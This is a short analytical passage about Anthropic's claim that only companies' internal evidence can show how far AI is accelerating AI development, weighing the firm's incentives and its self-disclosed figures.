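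Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic had reasons to want its pace noticed. Its chief executive was calling for an industry slowdown, and the company planned to go public that November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the best public alternatives to METR's estimate, the 1.7 in the Haiku document and the 26%, support the argument. Anthropic disclosed both figures, so analysts who used them were relying on what the company had chosen to publish.
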